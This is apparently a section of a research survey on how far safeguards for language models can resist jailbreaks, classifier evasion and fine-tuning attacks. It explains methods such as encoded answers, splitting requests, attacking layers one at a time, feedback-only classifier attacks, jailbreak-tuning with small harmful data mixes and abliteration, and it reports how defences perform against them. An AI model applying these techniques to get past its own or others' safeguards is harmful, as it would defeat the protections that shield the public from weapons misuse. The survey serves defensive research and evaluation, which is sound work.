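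Ordinary jailbreaks can exploit a milder version of the same gap by using a code that the model can read but a small filter can't. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) traces many jailbreaks to this difference in computing power.

A filter that checks the model's answers has more information to use. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for these filters, even ones more powerful than the model, but it applies only when harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

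An attacker can make harm harder to recognise by asking the model to encode its answer. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that must block any text from which the reader could recover forbidden content. Any innocent sentence could be decoded into a forbidden one using some code, and the filter cannot determine which codes the reader has, so it must block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter reads only the answer. A filter that also reads the user's instructions may find the code there.

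None of these theorems covers a safeguard that reads the model's internal activity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards as "blind to what happens inside the model". Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring that activity. They say such a monitor is often harder to evade than a text filter because it draws on the model's own understanding of what it is writing. A model that decrypts a hidden request has to represent the request somewhere to obey it, but a monitor may not recognise it.

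### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

More computing power doesn't help a filter if every message it checks really is harmless. Someone who wants the forbidden paper crane could ask in separate conversations how to make several basic folds, then combine them. Those folds appear in dozens of permitted figures, so the filter would be right to allow each message, but the attacker could still make the crane. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. Their examples come from malicious software, whose components often have innocent uses.

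Even a filter that permits only two answers can leak any text. The attacker tells the model to convert a forbidden text into ones and zeros, then asks for one digit at a time, using one permitted answer to mean one and the other to mean zero. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 questions. So if the model follows the instructions reliably and nothing blocks the questions, output filtering alone cannot be leakproof when it allows any choice of answers. But a provider would have a good chance of noticing an account that asked so many questions.

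The attacker also has to know which parts to ask for and how to join them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already has the forbidden text knows how to order them. Splitting a task therefore helps an attacker most when the parts are difficult and the assembly is easy, or when the model will also explain the plan.

Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation so far, because harmful intent may be spread over several messages. This doesn't help if the attacker splits the request across several accounts or different companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better filter to solve it.

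### Rules that no algorithm can apply perfectly

Whether a filter can be perfect depends partly on the rule it enforces. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it.

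An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can tell from the text of every possible program whether running it would do damage. A filter that blocks every harmful program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to argue that AI security has limits.

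These limits matter less in practice than they might seem to. Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of forbidden texts is finite, and in principle a perfect filter could simply list them all, though the list would be impossibly long. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem is about the number of texts a filter gets wrong and sets no minimum for its average error rate. Those texts could be infinitely many and still all be ones that nobody ever asks for.

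They also identify a case where perfect enforcement is possible. If the rule forbids specific actions, such as deleting a file, a monitor that sees every action before it happens and can block it will enforce the rule exactly. This is useful for AI systems that act on computers, but less useful when the harm comes from what a model tells someone.

### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can beat it, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called erase-and-check to counter attacks like those of Zou and colleagues, which attach a string of gibberish to a harmful request.

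The procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt, then erases tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit *d*, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt. The guarantee is:

If the filter flags a harmful prompt *P*, erase-and-check will block *P* + *A* for every string *A* of at most *d* tokens.

The proof is that one of the shortened versions is *P* itself, which the filter flags. If the filter's output is partly random, the chance of blocking *P* + *A* is at least the chance that the filter flags *P*.

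Researchers can test the guarantee without running attacks, because the certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 such prompts, and a smaller classifier trained for the task detected 100% of 120. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts and the classifier version passed 98%.

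The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt that arrives 40 tokens long, allowing for up to 20 hostile ones, the number of versions to check is:

| Position of the hostile tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 620 billion |

Kumar and colleagues measured how long it took to guard against hostile tokens scattered through a prompt, using the smaller classifier. Each prompt took 0.32 seconds when they allowed for two hostile tokens and 28 seconds when they allowed for six.

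The guarantee also requires the original request to remain in the prompt word for word, so it does not protect against an attacker who rewords, translates or splits up the request. It applies to a cover story wrapped around an intact request only if the story adds no more tokens than the limit, and most cover stories are longer than 20 tokens. It also does not apply to requests that the filter fails to recognise as harmful even when unaltered.

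Randomised smoothing, a technique borrowed from image recognition, relies on many attacks being fragile. In a version for language models called SmoothLLM, the defence makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on every copy and goes with the majority. If the changes ruin the attack in any one copy with probability *q*, the chance of ruining it in at least half of them is

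Σ (from *t* = *N*/2 to *N*) of C(*N*, *t*) *q*^*t* (1 − *q*)^(*N*−*t*),

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if *q* is 0.8, but only 37% of the time if *q* is 0.4. It also runs the model ten times for each request.

The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the value of *q*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the full certificate, which calculates *q* by assuming that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes assuming only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, and uses data from known attacks to set the numbers. A new attack may be more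 likely to work after such changes than the attacks in the data.

Erase-and-check avoids this problem because it flags a prompt if any one of the shortened versions is flagged, without needing a majority. Kumar and colleagues calculated that a majority vote over the same versions could protect against strings at most half as long as those erase-and-check can handle.

Researchers are still developing smoothing methods. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents one and reports that it also works against adaptive attacks. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds up to a stated number of token edits. Its classifier receives only a random selection of the prompt's tokens. A smaller selection is more likely to leave out the attacker's tokens, but it also gives the classifier less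 text to judge. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, notes that the SmoothLLM and erase-and-check certificates both depend on assumptions about where the hostile text sits in the prompt. When an attack doesn't fit those assumptions, the guarantee no longer applies and the user gets the answer the unprotected model would have given.

### Which kinds of resistance remain possible

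The impossibility theorems apply mainly to resistance in the sense that no attack can succeed. They give good reason to expect that a general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge will have some jailbreak, though they don't prove it for any particular model. No developer therefore knows how to meet a demand that no jailbreak be possible, such as the one the White House reportedly made. Compliance would also be very hard to verify. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that safety in this sense is a claim about every possible input, so passing any number of tests does not prove it.

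An attack can exist without being easy to find, so these theorems leave open whether safeguards can make attacks too hard to find or too expensive to carry out. Wolf and colleagues' prompts are short, but to write them an attacker needs a good imitation of the part of the model that behaves badly. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem are quick to produce, but the model they work on is designed to obey them. Neither theorem sets an upper limit on how much time or money an attacker might need to break a well-defended commercial system.

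The theorems also don't settle how much harm to expect. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying much the same factors as in the harm reading. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success does at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least 10 cents per use, or $100 million over a billion uses, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users. A better safeguard can lower the 1% success rate, and none of the theorems sets a minimum for that rate in real systems. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of a model's output specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker.

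## How much do classifiers and other layers around the model add?

Classifiers around a model seem to stop more attacks than the model's own refusals do. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of attempts from a red-teaming programme against Anthropic's Claude with different sets of safeguards. With no safeguards, about 16% of the attempts produced harmful help. Trained refusal lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the answers lowered it to 0.5%.

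The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing. The test may also understate how well trained refusal works, since participants wrote these attempts to get around it. But they were also trying to get around the classifiers, with much less success.

### The path of a request

A provider's layers act in order on a request for the forbidden paper crane. An input classifier can block the request before the model starts to answer. If it doesn't, the model may still refuse. If the model starts to comply, monitors can check its work in progress. One may read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Another may be a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the content is harmful. An output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can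 stop it partway through. Later, the provider can review the whole account and notice that a customer has asked about paper birds in many different ways.

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing these layers separately and together. Separate tests show which layer is weak, and combined tests can expose faults in how the layers connect. In Anthropic's red-teaming programme, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had worked, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

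### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which content to allow and which to block. For example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues used a version of Claude with no refusal training to write requests and answers in every category on the list. They then translated and paraphrased these, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They mixed in ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

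Adding examples from the categories that the rules define as harmless improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can be stricter about everything else without blocking too many innocent users.

The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Some harmful information can therefore get out before the classifier stops the answer. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, this happened in about 1.2% of cases.

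### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and 183 took an active part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An automated grader with a checklist counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

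None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the judge required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. The judge's errors may also have made the prototype look weaker than it was. Participants scored many of their points by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to cover items on the checklist.

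Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what partial success would be worth to an attacker who has to complete a process of 50 steps. They assumed that an unguarded model gets the attacker through each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers, they assumed a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one that works half the time, which gives

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step.

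Over 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the modeled chance of finishing from about 8% (0.95^50) to about 0.0002% (0.77^50), a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. This assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If attackers could retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the chance would be about 88% without the classifiers and 7% with them, only a 13-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues call their mathematical model illustrative and accept that real novices could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

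A later, more practical version used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. Automatically generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computing power. The attacks didn't change in response to the classifiers, so the test didn't measure how well the classifiers would work against people who adjusted their methods.

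In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get through a series of eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people did over the next two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

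The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, and the winners needed only part of that time. They also had advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and on its real service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

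### A cheaper and stronger version

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this design by scattering a request in fragments through harmless text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. For example, if a user tells the model that "napkin" will mean "crane", an answer about folding a napkin will look harmless to an output classifier that can't see that earlier message.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute, so they put a lighter check in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first check is a probe on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because it reuses calculations the model has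 already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

The table compares Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design with the three designs that followed. A break counts as "high-risk" if it got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

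| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk breaks | Breaks on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

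The clearest result is the reduction in extra compute. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Anthropic's claim that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system, after about 1,700 hours of attempts, depends on the definition of "universal". One participant found a high-risk break in 30 hours that worked on six of the eight target queries. Cunningham and colleagues at one point define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on "a majority of target queries", and six of eight is a majority. The claim holds only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight.

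The zero for the two classifiers in sequence is also incomplete, because it counts only jailbreaks found in the bounty programme, where participants made more than half a million attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, however, describes the same system as one that no attack had broken on all eight questions.

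With only one break, it is also hard to tell whether the final system is more robust than the others. If it were as breakable per attempt as the two classifiers in sequence, red-teamers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts. Even at the oldest design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Both figures treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. The campaigns also differed in their prizes, some of their questions and the model being protected.

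### When layers multiply and when they only add

Suppose a system has three layers, and each lets through 1 harmful attempt in 20. If the layers fail independently and an attempt has to pass all of them at once, the chance of success is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000,

so an attacker needs about 8,000 tries on average. But if the attacker can beat one layer, keep what worked and move on to the next, the average is only 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 tries. A combination lock has the same weakness. Three dials with 20 positions each allow 8,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can open the lock in at most 60 tries.

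Layers also protect better when their failures are independent. If one disguise tends to fool every layer, an attempt that gets past the first might have an even chance at each of the other two. The attacker would then need only about 80 tries, even without any clicks. This is a reason to combine layers that work differently. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and earlier work by Bailey and colleagues had shown that attackers can disguise a model's internal activity to evade this kind of monitor.

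*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker can beat the layers one at a time. The team, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, put an input classifier and an output classifier around the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is far too many for most uses and so favoured the defence. They then attacked the system with clearly harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of 40 rewordings of a request obtained a fully harmful answer.

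A standard persuasion attack succeeded on none of the requests. McKenzie and colleagues then found a way past each layer in turn and combined these into a staged attack, which succeeded on 71%. To build it, they needed to know which layer had blocked each failed attempt. When they had to develop the attack on a different set of classifiers and then use it on the target, it succeeded on 33%.

Commercial systems may be harder to beat in this way. McKenzie and colleagues used small, publicly available models as classifiers, and their output classifier checked only complete answers, whereas Anthropic's classifier checks each token as it appears. They say their transferred attack would not have worked against a token-by-token classifier. But they also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, so the approach is not limited to the system they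 built.

### What a blocked request gives away

The staged attack suggests that a system should not reveal which layer stopped a request. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4's programming interface disclosed this, and users of GPT-5 could work it out over several requests. The researchers recommend making every refusal look the same, whether it comes from the model or a classifier. Response times can also reveal the layer, so they suggest running a request through every layer even after one has flagged it, which uses computing power on requests the system will block anyway. To make transferred attacks harder, developers should also avoid publishing their classifiers or closely related ones.

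Secrecy has limits, however, because honest users want to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash in June after readers of a 319-page safety document discovered that Claude Fable 5 silently sent some requests about AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A provider can tell users that a safeguard has acted without saying which one. This would address most of the complaint and still deny attackers feedback that would help them defeat the safeguards one at a time.

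A skilled attacker can get past a classifier knowing only whether it blocks each request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) described an automated attack that used only this information to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The institute concluded that improving the classifiers may not be enough, and that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. A customer who sent 100 requests a day would take 18 years to send 660,000. The queries cost a few hundred dollars, so the price is unlikely to deter attackers. But the institute's researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they say that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary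 account banned. An attacker could spread the queries over a thousand accounts, and the provider would then have to recognise that the accounts were linked.

The attack also takes skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time, so the result matters most for threat models that include well-resourced attackers. Both companies have since added defences against this attack. The institute attacked an earlier setup than the probe-based system Anthropic tried out in December 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the newer system would fail in the same way.

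### The safety margin

A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider sets the score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it chooses to block, and says that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a larger margin, a jailbreak has to make a harmful request look clearly safe rather than just ambiguous.

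Most of the requests a classifier blocks may be harmless even if its error rate is tiny, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million seek help with a weapon, and that the classifier catches all of them while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. It would block those 10 and about 500 harmless requests. At the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's 2025 classifier, it would block about 3,800 harmless requests.

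Wrongful blocks mainly affect students and scientists whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. The 2025 version wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in the graduate-level test GPQA. In a sample of chemistry conversations from real chatbot users, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. An average over all traffic understates the rate for these users, because most people never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the wrongful blocks come from using a small model to classify difficult science.

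Classifiers can block many harmless requests, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune (2026) at launch that the model's safeguards would block some, and Understanding AI gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict they were. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology, and its post on improving Fable 5's biology safeguards says the classifier now blocks many fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's support pages still advise against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, because the safeguards block a large fraction of questions in fields such as virology and toxicology. Blocked biology questions may go to a less capable model, so a researcher can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

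A provider can reduce this problem by checking who its users are. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity checks and tiered access among the measures developers use, and a company could apply a narrower margin to a verified vaccine laboratory than to an anonymous account. But attackers would then have a reason to steal or fake a laboratory's credentials, and independent researchers would still face the wider margin.

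## Do safeguards survive fine-tuning and changes to the weights?

A classifier can block a model's answers, but it does not protect the model's weights. An attacker who can change the weights can remove the model's trained refusals, and research since 2023 has found that this is usually cheap.

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program takes a few example conversations and adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to give the answers in them. Because refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, a few examples of the model complying with harmful requests can undo it. Those examples don't contradict anything the model has learned about chemistry or grammar, so it usually keeps its abilities.

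Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were among the first to show how little fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's safeguards. In one of their attacks, they fine-tuned a model on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught it to play an obedient character. The model then answered harmful questions of almost any kind.

Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. One likely reason is that they contain almost entirely helpful answers, so training on them pushes the model toward helping with any request. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

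### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

Some providers now screen the data customers upload for fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The researchers attacked five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon's cloud service offered for fine-tuning. These included the most capable models that each company then let customers fine-tune, although Claude 3 Haiku was already old and small. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

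Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Each harmful training example contains a jailbreak, a request and a full answer, so the model learns to comply whenever that jailbreak appears. The attacker then uses the same jailbreak on the fine-tuned model. To get past screening of the training data, the researchers made only 2% of the examples harmful, or about 100 in 5,000.

An automated judge scored the models' answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most effective version of the fine-tuning combined harmful examples with jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, and it scored 0.8 or more. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same harmful examples without a jailbreak scored only about 0.35. Without any fine-tuning, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on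 Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

A fine-tuning job for the attack cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. For GPT-4.1, the team needed ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept almost all of it after the attack.

These scores show that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were correct. The judge could tell whether an answer was clear and specific, but could not check whether a recipe would work. Whether the answers are correct is the most important open question, according to Murphy and colleagues, because every model they attacked scored close to the maximum.

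Data screening limited the damage in some cases. Google's service did not screen training data, so the team could also train on only harmful examples. This made Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness about 50 percentage points higher than training on the 2% mixture did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the 2% mixture already worked so well. Stricter screening might not have helped much, because in tests on two small open-weight models, ten harmful examples in 5,000 could remove refusals almost entirely.

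Some attacks use training data in which a filter can't detect anything harmful. For example, an attacker can train a model to read and write in a secret code, so that the harmful examples look like gibberish or even ordinary English. A filter that checks examples one at a time will pass all of them, because the harm comes from what the examples teach together.

### Auditing the finished model

A provider can also inspect the fine-tuned model. This is hard because a model trained with a secret code may refuse every harmful request in plain English and comply only with requests in the code. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could read the training data before testing the model. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could also question both the original and fine-tuned models, run a standard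 set of 330 harmful requests, and write programs. It worked out some codes from the training examples, asked harmful questions in them and decoded the replies.

The researchers tested the agent on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each one 20 times. The agent gave each audit a risk score from 0 to 10. It caught attacks 56.2% of the time when it had all its tools and the threshold was set so that 1% of the audits of harmless jobs raised a false alarm. Running the standard requests alone caught them 19.4% of the time. In a separate test, a lead agent reviewed ten audits of the same job and then gave a verdict. This method caught attacks 49.4% of the time with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits using the same tools.

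The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only five harmless jobs, and real customers upload far more varied data. A rate of 1% means a single false alarm in 100 audits of those jobs. Even if the true rate were 1%, the agent would flag many more harmless jobs than malicious ones. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then in 100,000 jobs it would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs.

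Some of these customers' models might really have become less safe. One harmless test job trained a model in Kashmiri, and that model occasionally answered harmful questions, though not very usefully. A capable agent may also jailbreak a normal model and wrongly attribute its success to the fine-tuning.

An attacker can also try again. If each job had a 44% chance of escaping detection, the attacker would need 2.3 jobs on average, costing about $115 at the prices Murphy and colleagues paid. If the provider closed an account after each detection, opening new accounts would be a bigger obstacle than the fee. The attacker would probably do better than 44% by choosing the attacks that the agent is worst at spotting or by planting text in the training data to mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

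### Training a model to resist tampering

With an open-weight model, nobody can screen the attacker's fine-tuning data or audit the result, so any defence has to be in the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which extends adversarial training from hostile prompts to hostile fine-tuning.

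TAR starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round, the training program simulates attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful text for 64 steps. It measures how much harmful ability the attacked version has regained, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would regain less. Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 rounds to protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge. In symbols, TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimise

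*a* × E[L_TR(attack(*θ*))] + *b* × L_retain(*θ*),

where attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is low when the original still works well on harmless text, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them.

How well a model resisted fine-tuning attacks depended heavily on how its training measured safety. An earlier method trained the model to make the attacker's training error as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this produced very large errors during the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then succeeded. They instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token after an attack, and it eventually learned to resist the entire simulated attack.

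"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR, a training method meant to keep safeguards working after fine-tuning, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test uses multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on biosecurity. RMU, an existing unlearning method, lowered this to 31.2%, but the score rose to an average of 64.9% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them.

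This protection lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the average loss across the three subjects tested was 10.6 points. TAR was also much less successful at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some attacks worked better than others against TAR, including ones that changed the weights in unusually large or small steps, but they expected that further work could easily fix these weaknesses. In December 2024, however, a study led by Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that simple variations on the fine-tuning attacks could defeat TAR. O'Brien and colleagues cite that study and another by Che and colleagues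 as evidence that TAR resists fine-tuning poorly and makes a model less fluent and capable. They left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

Other defences have followed the same pattern as TAR. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best resist only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

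### Searching for the attack that works best

An attacker who has a model's weights can try many settings and keep the best result. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *TamperBench* by attacking 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five had added defences. Seven of the attacks were malicious, and the other two fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

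The researchers kept the settings that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general ability test by more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can look successful even though it has ruined the model. For instance, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that one attack produced scored 18% on the ability test, down from 59%. Such a model may agree to any request but give little useful help.

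Every model failed against at least one attack, and the most successful attack on each scored above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Murphy and colleagues used. Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack against 14 of the 21 models. Fine-tuning on harmless data was much less effective but still weakened refusals. Its average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

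Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

TAR lowered the worst score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the TAR model was much less useful than the ordinary model. Even before an attack, it answered only about 18% of the ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Failure to follow the required answer format accounted for 8 percentage points of the difference, but most of it came from wrong answers.

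Defences of this kind may be more useful to companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because these companies can enforce limits on data and training length, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, after tuning two defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

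### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. But if the model still has the dangerous knowledge, the attacker can try to extract it another way. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried deleting the refusal direction from the weights, which is widely known as abliteration, and starting the model's answer with an agreeable opening.

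They tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to deter harmful fine-tuning by arranging the weights so that a fine-tuning step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. Abliteration involves no fine-tuning steps, so it doesn't trigger this decline.

On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 13% without any attack and 85% after abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals. With SEAM, a defense against harmful fine-tuning, abliteration raised the rate from 2% to 73%. With TAR, another such defense, the rate rose only from 5% to 26%. Writing the start of the model's answer for it had much less effect on models of this size, although it worked better on smaller ones.

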